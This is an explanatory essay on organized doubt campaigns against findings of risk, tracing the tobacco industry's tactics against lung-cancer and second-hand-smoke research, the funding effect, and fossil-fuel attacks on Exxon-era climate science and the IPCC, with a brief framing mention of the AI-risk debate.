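# Organized doubt campaigns against scientific findings of risk, and whether AI risk assessments face the same

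## What is a doubt campaign, and what does it attack?

In mid-December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. They set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the committee was to insist that nobody had proved any harm and to assure smokers that the best scientists were looking into it. Half a century later, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that a racketeering conspiracy had begun with that meeting, as CNN's *Judge rules against Big Tobacco* (2006) reported.

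The executives' effort is the best-known case of a doubt campaign, an organized attempt to make a finding of risk look less certain than the evidence makes it, in order to prevent or delay action. They were not the first. The sugar industry had founded its own research body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program*. Makers of chemicals, fuels, drugs and drink have since used similar methods. People on both sides of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) now make the same charge. Some critics accuse AI companies and their backers of playing down the dangers to escape regulation. Others say that the warnings are the real campaign, and that the people issuing them stand to gain from the rules they ask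 for.

By definition, a doubt campaign is organized. SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies* quotes the minutes of the Plaza meeting, where company presidents agreed on a long-term, continuing program. Liggett & Myers, the company that did not attend, thought it better to ignore the controversy. Whether something is a doubt campaign also depends on how strong the evidence is. Someone who calls a weak finding weak is not running one, however much money is at stake.

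A doubt campaign also doesn't have to involve lying. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines "manufactured doubt" more narrowly, as deliberately altering and misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. That definition might exclude a campaign that funds honest studies of everything except its own product. *Manufacturing uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) uses broader wording that covers opponents of regulation who question the validity of the evidence behind it. Taken literally, this would include some people who question the evidence in good faith.

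Seth Baum distinguishes two kinds of skepticism by the speaker's purpose. Intellectual skepticism is doubt meant to improve understanding, while politicized skepticism is publicly voiced doubt meant to achieve something else. One remark can serve both purposes, and telling them apart requires separate tests because the speaker's methods are not enough to go on. Goldberg and Vandenberg list 28 tactics from five cases and warn that several have honest uses, since health advocates with strong evidence also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences.

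People discount what a company says about its own product, so campaigns often speak through a front group, an organization that presents itself as independent but that an interested party set up or funds. Coca-Cola, for example, created a Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness to give health professionals its version of the facts about nutrition (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021, *The Science for Profit Model*). The cigarette makers' committee had its offices one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building (Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). John Hill, the firm's founder, had seen that advertising could not win back public confidence, because everyone knows that advertisements are self-interested. Science had a reputation for being disinterested, and Hill's staff decided to take control of it (Brandt, *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette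 Century*). Hill later wrote that his profession should do away with "paper groups" posing as independent, though he had helped create one himself (SourceWatch, *Health and Morality*).

Much of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from a few writers who went through the companies' files. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tobacco industry's tactics through other disputes, including the one over global warming, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* still relies on their account. Robert Proctor's *Golden Holocaust* (2011) has the fullest history of the cigarette makers' committee, from its conception to its dissolution under a 1998 legal settlement. According to Science News, the epidemiologist David Michaels encountered the practice as an Energy Department official dealing with beryllium, a metal used at nuclear weapons plants. His *Doubt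 Is Their Product* (2008) showed that raising doubt had become a trade, with consultants who do it for one industry after another.

### From study to rule

A finding of risk goes through several stages before it becomes law. Researchers collect data and publish studies. A body of experts then reviews the studies and writes a consensus assessment, a report to governments on what the experts know, how certain they are, and what they dispute. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking is a classic example. Few ministers will read hundreds of pages, so someone condenses the assessment into a summary for officials, and the press reports an even shorter version to the public. Finally, a regulator, legislature or treaty conference decides whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The strength of evidence it requires is called the evidentiary standard.

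Much of the research in this chain is done for the sake of the last step. Jasanoff (1992) described a kind of public science, done to regulate risks, that became established at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) after 1970. Companies can therefore often see a rule coming while the studies are still under way, and they can stop it by blocking any one step. If the assessment never appears, for example, even good studies are unlikely to lead to a rule.

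The first target of a doubt campaign is the data. Legg and colleagues, who reviewed 68 publications covering eight industries, cite a mining company in Papua New Guinea that underestimated the harm from its mine by leaving some variables unmeasured and ignoring background levels of chemicals. They also cite a trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal that appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so anyone counting papers would have counted one trial as six. A company can also demand the raw data behind someone else's unwelcome finding and reanalyze them under different assumptions until the effect is no longer statistically significant.

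Pressure on researchers can work even if their study survives. Drug companies have threatened legal action against researchers who tried to publish unfavorable results. After one researcher found that children liked Joe Camel, a cartoon cigarette mascot, R.J. Reynolds went to court and obtained the lab books and the participants' personal information. That could deter others from studying cigarette advertising.

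A doubt campaign can attack the procedure of the body assessing a risk, including whom it hears, what evidence it admits and when it must finish. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" tactics, which the congressman Thomas Bliley helped to carry out, delayed an EPA risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. This delay did not depend on refuting any study. The companies were less confrontational with a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. Philip Morris approached the committee, pointed to Canadian expert panels that included industry scientists, and stressed the importance of involving all stakeholders. The committee then invited the companies to take part. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the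 Smoke*, this made the health establishment and the industry look like two legitimate sides in need of a mediator, and the companies were satisfied with the report that followed. Their satisfaction does not prove that they changed the report, but they later used its principles to pursue their own regulatory aims.

The easiest way to attack the summary for officials is to supply a rival one. The International Centre for Alcohol Policies, which the drinks industry funded, sent policymakers in low- and middle-income countries a publication called *Drinking in Context* for use as a policy brief. Critics said it misrepresented the public health view. An official with little time to compare two briefs may never learn who funded each one.

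Journalists can help spread doubt without any ill will. Companies have demanded coverage in the name of balance, and a reporter who agrees may give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. This false balance makes the question look evenly split. The damage can extend beyond that question. *The Policy Dystopia Model* describes how uncritical reporting of tobacco "controversies" led some readers to conclude that a scientific study can be found to support any position.

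That leaves the standard of proof. An attack here is the least visible of all, because a higher standard can defeat a finding without anyone disputing it. Michaels, writing for Project Syndicate, illustrates the stakes with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. The physician John Snow mapped the households of the sick, saw that people who drank from one water source were at the highest risk, and recommended taking the handle off the pump. Scientists identified the bacterium some thirty years later. (Snow himself allowed that the outbreak was already waning, so the handle may have saved fewer lives than the textbook story has it. He was still right to act on what he had.)

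In a modern version of the attack, tobacco companies campaigned under the name "Good Epidemiology" for a rule that would throw out any finding that did not show a relative risk above two. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. For second-hand smoke it is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so exposure raises the rates by about 20 and 30 percent, and the rule would have thrown out both findings.

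The threshold of two makes some sense in a courtroom. If the relative risk is R, exposure accounts for a share (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people. At R = 2 that share is one half, so above two the exposure more likely than not caused a given patient's illness. At 1.3 the share is 23 percent, and a single plaintiff would struggle to prove causation. But a regulator needs to know how many people will fall ill. Suppose ten in every hundred unexposed people develop heart disease. At a relative risk of 1.3, thirteen in every hundred exposed people do, which comes to 30,000 more patients for every million people exposed. Under the rule of two, regulators would have ignored them. A small excess can come from bias or from some other habit that exposed people share, but better studies can address that problem without discarding every result below a cutoff.

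The companies failed to get this rule into European Union law but had more success in the United States. According to Legg and colleagues, Philip Morris was the driving force behind the Information Quality Act, which gave outside parties a way to challenge the science that federal agencies rely on. Chemical, food and fossil-fuel companies then used it. Tobacco's partners in trying to change by law how research is judged included the American Petroleum Institute, the National Rifle Association and the American Iron and Steel Institute, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained in the presence of conflicting interests?* These groups had little stake in cigarettes, but a higher standard of evidence helps anyone who fears a scientific finding.

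### Lobbying, rumor and secrecy

Companies also fight regulation through ordinary lobbying, in which they may accept the scientific finding and dispute only the remedy. In 1994 the Clinton administration at first proposed a cigarette tax of two dollars a pack to help pay for its health plan. *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations in the defeat of the 1994 Clinton health care plan* shows from the tobacco companies' internal papers that they opposed any increase, then from July accepted a compromise of 45 cents phased in over five years. A legislature can settle a dispute over the size of a tax by compromise, but it can't settle whether smoking causes cancer that way. The same companies were also contesting the science in those years, so the term "doubt campaign" applies to particular activities rather than to whole companies.

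Much false talk about risk has no organizer. Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff (2021), in *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire*, distinguish the deliberate search for weaknesses in studies, meant to explain away their conclusions, from the widespread misinformation that people share with one another. In practice, the deliberate effort adds to what people share. Goldberg and Vandenberg call the organizers "manufacturers" of doubt and the people who pass it on, knowingly or not, "perpetuators". Government agencies have mostly been perpetuators, accepting what lobbyists gave them. But not only companies are manufacturers. Goldberg and Vandenberg also count the US government as one over perchlorate, a rocket chemical with which the Defense Department had contaminated drinking water.

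A doubt campaign attacks a finding that is already public, which distinguishes it from secrecy, which keeps a finding from the public. Philip Morris practiced secrecy when rat experiments on nicotine addiction began to produce results it didn't want, and it ordered the scientist to close the laboratory and kill the animals. Gambling companies have done so by making researchers sign away the right to publish. Documents a company hid can later show that its public doubts were insincere. Goldberg and Vandenberg relied on documents released through lawsuits for all five of their cases, and they think a case would be hard to make without them. Legg and colleagues found that the tobacco industry used all 19 of the strategies they identified, while the gambling industry used only 10. But tobacco's files have been open for decades, and the reviewers caution that a gap in their table does not mean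 that an industry did nothing.

### Assessments between rivals

Within one country, people can repair a damaged assessment. If lobbyists discredit one panel, a court can make companies hand over their files, a legislature can call witnesses, or a national academy can convene another panel. The government's decision then binds even those who still disbelieve the assessment. Rival states have no shared authority above them, so each will hold back only if it chooses to. Each also has a reason to distrust the other's experts, because a government that was behind in a technology and wanted the leader to slow down would benefit from announcing that the technology was dangerous. Other states may therefore dismiss such an announcement even if it is true.

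People can distrust foreign experts even when their countries are not rivals. Ernst Wynder, an American, visited the British Ministry of Health in 1953. His study of smoking and lung cancer had come out just before the famous British one, but officials there doubted his scientific objectivity, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*. The two countries were close allies and had nothing strategic at stake in the question.

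Rival governments that distrust each other's risk assessments can commission a joint one, in which each side's own experts have a right to object. When those experts sign, each government hears the finding from people it already trusts. Such a panel takes years to build. If a doubt campaign convinces one government that the panel was biased, only the two national assessments remain, and each government discounts the other's. The campaign is also easier than a domestic one because it can target whichever government is more receptive. Persuading one is enough, since a government that fears its rival is unlikely to restrain itself alone.

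Two separate national panels that reached the same conclusion might do as well as a joint one, or better, because neither government could have pressured the other's scientists. But each side would have to publish enough of its evidence for the other to check, which is a lot to ask when the technology has military uses.

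## How did the tobacco industry keep the question of harm open?

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. But the evidence that frightened the companies came later. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. Doll and Hill found 2 nonsmokers among 649 men with lung cancer and 27 among 649 men with other diseases. In late 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that 44 percent of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer.

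In 1953 a careful scientist could still object to the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, because patients might misremember how much they had smoked and results from mouse skin might not apply to human lungs. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who was also a consultant to the British cigarette makers, later argued that an inherited trait might dispose people both to smoke and to get cancer. But researchers were already testing such objections. Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking first and then tracked who died of what, so that the faulty memories of sick people could not distort the result. By 1956 the heaviest smokers among the doctors were dying of lung cancer at more than twenty times the rate of the nonsmokers. The companies began their campaign while some doubt was reasonable and continued it long after that doubt had become unreasonable.

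The executives met John Hill the day after they gathered at the Plaza Hotel, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*. He wanted the word "research" in the new committee's name. On his advice, they would look for scientists who already doubted the link, make those scientists better known, and pay for work that kept the argument going.

On January 4, 1954, the companies announced the committee in more than 400 newspapers, in an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They told readers that authorities disagreed about what caused lung cancer and that there was no proof that cigarettes did. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to help pay for research into all aspects of tobacco and health. Most of the scientific statements were individually defensible at the time. The promise was harder to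 keep, because it committed the companies to finding out whether smoking was harmful and to putting their customers first if it was.

Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who put great weight on heredity as a cause of cancer, became the committee's scientific director. The committee gave grants to established scientists at good universities. Much of the money went to research on heredity and the general biology of disease, and little to research on whether cigarettes caused cancer. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the grantees in 1989, the great majority said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies could cite their research program as a sign that the question was open, even though most of the researchers they funded thought it was settled.

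*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on the files of Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), and found that company lawyers helped choose which outside projects to fund and that scientific merit played little part in the choice. According to a passage from Oreskes and Conway in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, Little's committee sent a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to 176,800 American doctors, and sent another 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. A poll two years later found little alarm among the press or the public.

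In 1969, fifteen years into the campaign, someone at Brown & Williamson proposed answering the "anti-cigarette forces" by printing defensive text in the company's advertisements. In the most famous sentence in the companies' files, the author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at the author's name. The memo is strong evidence that someone wanted to create a controversy. It is weaker evidence of what the company knew, although readers often take the sentence as a confession that the company knew the truth. The author went on to say that a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and may have believed that those facts favored cigarettes.

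Other industry papers are better evidence of what the companies knew. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, the R.J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the literature for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in July 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* explains that the memo became public only because a man working for one of the company's law firms stole it.

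In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying arm, described the method as a holding strategy. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute* quotes the memo as saying that this consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". According to a longer extract on SourceWatch, it also meant presenting more research as the only way to settle the question. Unlike a flat denial, a call for more research cannot be proved wrong. Panzer worried that this was no longer enough for the public. He wanted to offer smokers another explanation to believe in, such as the idea that people of a certain constitution are prone to both smoking and disease.

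### Second-hand smoke and the EPA

In the 1980s the dispute spread to secondhand smoke. This threatened sales in a new way, because a government that lets smokers harm themselves may still stop them from harming others. In 1981 a Japanese researcher, Takeshi Hirayama, reported more lung cancer among nonsmoking women whose husbands smoked. The tobacco companies then produced their own study of Japanese couples to refute him. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* reports that, to hide their involvement, they considered paying for it through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they funded.

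The US assessment that tobacco companies most feared came from the EPA. In a report dated December 1992, the agency classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. *The tobacco industry's political efforts to derail the EPA report on ETS* (Muggli, Hurt and Repace, 2004) describes several ways the companies had tried to prevent the report. (ETS, or environmental tobacco smoke, was the industry's term for second-hand smoke.) The companies lobbied the first Bush administration for an executive order imposing new risk assessment standards on federal agencies. They also asked it to hand the subject to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, so that the EPA would have no need to publish. Congressman Bliley's pressure over procedure, rather than this lobbying,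 delayed the report.

Once the report was out, the companies and their allies sued, which kept it in legal dispute for almost ten years. They had at least one reasonable argument. The EPA had pooled eleven American studies and found a relative risk of 1.19, but it reported a 90 percent confidence interval instead of the usual 95 percent, which made it easier to call the result significant. The agency reasoned that it needed to test in only one direction because nobody expected smoke to protect people from cancer. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina threw out the main chapters on lung cancer. An appeals court reversed the decision in December 2002. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA* welcomed this as a victory for the report, but the judges had ruled only that courts could not review a report with no regulatory force. They did not decide who was right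 about the science.

Tobacco companies also paid for what looked like spontaneous scientific disagreement. In 1991 Stanton Glantz and William Parmley published an article in *Circulation* linking second-hand smoke to heart disease. The journal printed three critical letters. The tobacco industry had generated all three, and only one disclosed it, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009). The Tobacco Institute paid the biochemist Joseph Wu $3,867 for a letter that *Circulation* rejected. Another consultant, Larry Holcomb, charged $3,825 for his response, at $225 an hour. The statistician Nathan Mantel offered to write one for about $60,000, but Philip Morris turned him down for budgetary reasons. These sums were trivial for a cigarette company. Readers would have needed some effort to see through the letters, because they raised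 ordinary scientific objections about diet or the choice of studies.

Philip Morris also targeted research funding. In 1994 Glantz won a $598,686 grant from the National Cancer Institute, partly to study the industry's influence on state politics. A company plan written soon afterward singled him out. It proposed advertisements to embarrass scientists in front of their peers, letters to their deans, and a message to health agencies that "sloppy" tobacco research was no longer "cost-free". In March 1995 a group called the 130/10 Club ran a newspaper advertisement against the grant. Its organizer headed a smokers' association that Philip Morris supported, though the company denied any involvement. Because later events matched the plan so closely, Landman and Glantz infer that the company carried it out. Their inference is persuasive, but Glantz was himself the plan's target.

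### Sound science

Philip Morris's strategists knew that a tobacco company could not easily lead an attack on the EPA's credibility. They thought they could defeat the agency only by uniting all its enemies, including companies worried about food additives or car exhaust. So in 1993 the public relations firm APCO set up a front group for Philip Morris called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC). The name was meant to recall the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

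TASSC was meant to look like a grassroots organization of scientists and policymakers, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001). It campaigned for "sound science" and against "junk science" in general, which let Philip Morris attack the evidence on second-hand smoke without mentioning cigarettes. The company's "Good Epidemiology" rules served the same purpose. The Chemical Manufacturers Association first proposed a version of these rules. Philip Morris modified it and was involved in seminars about the rules in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000.

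Some people in the industry doubted these rules because they saw that epidemiologists would never agree to ignore every relative risk below two. Others feared that stricter standards would produce better studies, which would be harder to attack. The industry eventually gave up on using the rules against their intended target, a European study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO).

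### The campaign against the IARC study

IARC had started the study in 1988. Researchers at 12 centers in seven European countries interviewed 650 nonsmokers with lung cancer and 1,542 without it about the smoke they had breathed over their lives. In 1993 Philip Morris began planning to delay the study, influence the wording of its conclusions and limit its effect on governments. It then set up a task force with BAT, R.J. Reynolds and three other companies. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) is the source of much of what is known about this. The paper found that the IARC study cost about $2 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million against it in a single year and up to $4 million on its own research.

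The companies first hoped to stop the study by getting donor governments to cut or redirect IARC's budget, but they dropped the idea when they saw how little influence they had. They then sent consultants to talk to the investigators. Some were open about their work for the industry, such as the statistician Peter Lee, who spent four hours at IARC discussing methods. Others were not open about it, including Giuseppe Lojacono, whom IARC's researchers knew only as a colleague and former professor of public health. They were astonished to learn years later that he had been reporting to Philip Morris. *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (World Health Organization, 2000) found that the companies learned some preliminary results through these contacts. According to the same report, Paolo Boffetta, who coordinated the study, said that many of the consultants' reports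 looked exaggerated or invented, and that one described a meeting that never took place. This is a reason for caution about the companies' files, since consultants have an interest in seeming well informed to the clients who pay them.

The industry's main scientific argument to IARC concerned misclassification. Some people who say they have never smoked are former smokers, and if they tend to marry smokers, their cancers will make second-hand smoke look more dangerous than it is. This is a real problem in such studies, but IARC examined it, concluded that the resulting error was very small, and did not change its estimate.

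The companies also paid for research they could use to counter the study. One project measured smoke exposure in 16 American cities. Its researchers grouped workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* shows that the same data, arranged differently, indicate substantial exposure at work.

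The press campaign finally succeeded. The companies had rehearsed for the study's release with a simulation in April 1996 and a workshop that September. In early 1998, months before the full paper appeared, IARC included a short abstract of the results in a routine report. It gave a relative risk of 1.16 for people married to smokers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.44. The data were roughly consistent with anything from a 7 percent reduction in lung cancer to a 44 percent increase. Because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, the result was not statistically significant. But the best estimate was a 16 percent increase, in line with earlier studies. The study was too small to settle the matter alone. Judging by the width of the interval, IARC would have needed more than four times as many people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of that size.

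BAT told reporters that the risk from passive smoking was either nonexistent or too small to measure meaningfully. On March 8, 1998, the *Sunday Telegraph* ran the headline "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official" and accused the WHO of withholding the study. The WHO replied the next day, but its tobacco program had not known that the results were coming, and newspapers in several countries repeated the story. *The Times* had made the same mistake in 1986, when it reported "no significant danger" based on a study that included only 47 married nonsmokers with lung cancer. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that the study's results could neither demonstrate an effect nor exclude a substantial one. The industry's British advisory council was using the *Times* report within three days.

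The companies could also get a paid consultant onto the body assessing a risk. When fungicides used on tobacco were suspected of causing cancer, an industry research association called CORESTA hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a former pesticide chief at the World Health Organization (WHO). CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 over two years while he served as a temporary adviser to the United Nations panel evaluating those chemicals, and nobody told the WHO. In 1993 the panel set a safe intake level, as CORESTA had hoped. WHO officials insisted that Vettorazzi had not written the working papers or made the decision, but WHO investigators could not verify this because the panel had kept no minutes.

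### The funding effect

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the industry's influence on the literature as a whole in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 106 reviews they collected from 1980 to 1995, 39 (37 percent) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39.

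| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known tie | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status to see whether these could explain the difference. Only affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two of the affiliated reviews found harm.

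Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the odds ratio as "88 times more likely", which cannot be right because 13 percent of the other authors also found no harm. Odds are the number who reached a conclusion divided by the number who didn't. They were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94, or 88 after the adjustments.

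This is the classic measurement of a funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that favor whoever paid for them. Barnes and Bero could not tell whether money had changed anyone's mind. The companies may mostly have picked people who already agreed with them, as Hill had advised in 1953. Either way, an official who counted reviews would have found that more than a third dissented, compared with about one in eight of those by authors with no known industry tie. He or she would have had trouble correcting for this, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

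Some bodies of research that include industry-funded studies are less skewed than others. The January 2025 edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review by the Cochrane network of medical researchers, reached the same conclusions with and without the studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies.

### What the campaign achieved

American cigarette consumption fell from about 3,900 per adult in 1952 to about 3,550 in 1954, after newspapers reported the cancer findings. It then recovered and peaked at about 4,350 in 1963, before declining slowly after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 33 percent in 1980 and 21 percent in 2006, the year of Judge Kessler's racketeering judgment. By 2022 the share was under 12 percent.

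Regulation was also slow. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. It did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009, 59 years after the studies by Wynder and Graham and by Doll and Hill. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on workplace smoking in 1994 but withdrew it in 2001. That left smoking bans in offices and bars to states and cities, and only some passed them. Ireland, by contrast, banned workplace smoking nationwide in 2004.

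The doubt campaign explains only part of the delay. Cigarette sales recovered after 1954 as smokers switched to filter cigarettes, which grew from about 1 percent of the American market in 1950 to about half in 1960. Filters may have reassured smokers more than anything Little said. Addiction mattered even more. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten in 1969, yet more than a third of adults were still smoking. Many of them already believed the finding but could not stop.

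Ordinary lobbying also explains part of the slow regulation. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would require health warnings in cigarette advertisements as well as on packs. Congress passed a law the next year that required a weaker warning, on packs only, and barred the commission and the states from requiring more. Legislators from tobacco-growing states could vote for that law even if they accepted the science.

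The campaign's own effect is easiest to see where it delayed a particular document. Without the campaign, the EPA would probably have published its report in 1990 or 1991. Richard Hurt, one of Muggli's co-authors, told HealthDay's *Study* that smoke-free workplaces would have spread faster and more widely if the industry had not damaged public confidence in the report. That seems likely, though he gave no estimate. For active smoking, where the campaign was longest and the most people died, it is much harder to say what would have happened without it.

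When sick smokers later sued the tobacco companies, the companies had a reason to say that their decades of disputing the danger had made no difference to what smokers believed. Their lawyers argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so a person who started in 1962 had only himself to blame, as the historian Robert Proctor complained in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

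## How did fossil-fuel interests and their allies attack the climate assessments?

A country can restrict smoking without waiting for its neighbors, but if it cuts greenhouse gas emissions alone, it pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Governments therefore needed an account of the risk that they could all accept before they bargained over who would cut what. In 1988 the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to provide one.

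The IPCC assesses studies that other scientists have published and does no research of its own, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *The IPCC*. One recent volume cites more than 14,000 publications, according to Edwards in *Peer Review* (2022). Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the IPCC's authors must respond to every comment. National delegates then meet some of the authors and approve a Summary for Policymakers word by word. They only "accept" the long chapters, which means they trust the authors to have dealt properly with the comments. This process is slow and tends to produce cautious sentences, but a government that has approved every word of a summary can't easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda.

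### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon had forecasts of global warming before the IPCC existed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 testable projections. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

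Supran and his colleagues compared the warming per decade in each projection with the warming measured up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero, and 10 of the 16 passed. But a forecaster who understands the climate perfectly can still fail this test by misjudging how much coal and oil people will burn. So the researchers also divided the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Twelve of the 16 passed that test. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, depending on the test and on whether one counts projections or the graphs and tables they came from.

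Wide error bars make such a test easier to pass, but Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent. The company's projections averaged 67 percent, so their errors were about a third as large as those of the no-change forecast. Eighteen models by academic and government scientists averaged 69 percent. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists projected 0.19°C.

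The company's executives were meanwhile telling the public something else.

| Question | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can models predict warming? | Average skill score of 67 percent | Chief executive Rex Tillerson in 2013: models are "not competent" |
| What difference would 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide make? | 1.3°C more warming (1982 projection) | Tillerson in 2015: "We do not really know" |
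| When could scientists detect human-caused warming? | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004: uncertainties still limited any judgment of the human role |

A 1988 Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Exxon's own scientists had not emphasized it in their briefings to management. Their warming estimates had a margin of error of about 21 percent either way, a range that excluded zero warming.

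Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read, so this was not secrecy of the kind Philip Morris practiced with its rat laboratory. The projections show that the company had good forecasts, including one in a 1982 briefing that went to many Exxon managers, but they cannot show what Tillerson personally believed. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert help to some of the plaintiffs suing oil companies, but other researchers can check their arithmetic against the same graphs.

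### The accusations against Ben Santer

In November 1995 delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to finish the scientific part of the IPCC's second assessment. They approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". This was the IPCC's strongest statement yet on human influence, although caveats made up three quarters of the paragraph containing it. The evidence was in chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

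Reviewers and delegates had asked for changes to that chapter, and the US government had written beforehand that the authors should revise their text after the discussion in Madrid. Santer revised it in early December. Among other changes, he cut a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. He didn't send the chapter out for another review, and the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome later that month.

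The following spring the Global Climate Coalition (1996), a lobby group for oil, coal and utility companies, compared the October draft with the final chapter. Its staff wrote a nine-page analysis titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", a phrase that recalled ethnic cleansing in the Bosnian war. They sent it to the press and, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hot Politics*, to Congress and the White House. The trade paper *Energy Daily* carried the accusations on May 22.

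On June 12, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, brought the accusations to a much larger audience. In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Seitz (1996) wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He counted more than 15 sections of chapter 8 that had been changed or deleted after the scientists accepted it. He quoted three of the deleted sentences, including one stating that no study had "positively attributed" the observed change to human causes. He wrote that Santer must presumably take the major responsibility, and he proposed that governments abandon the IPCC's scientific work and find more reliable advisers. Seitz was not a climate scientist, had not been in Madrid, and had not asked Santer or the IPCC's officers for an explanation.

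Santer and 40 colleagues replied. The *Journal* printed their letter without the 40 names. It also cut more than half of a letter from the IPCC's chairman and two other officers, including their account of how the review worked, as the American Meteorological Society and UCAR complained in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996). (UCAR is a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere.)

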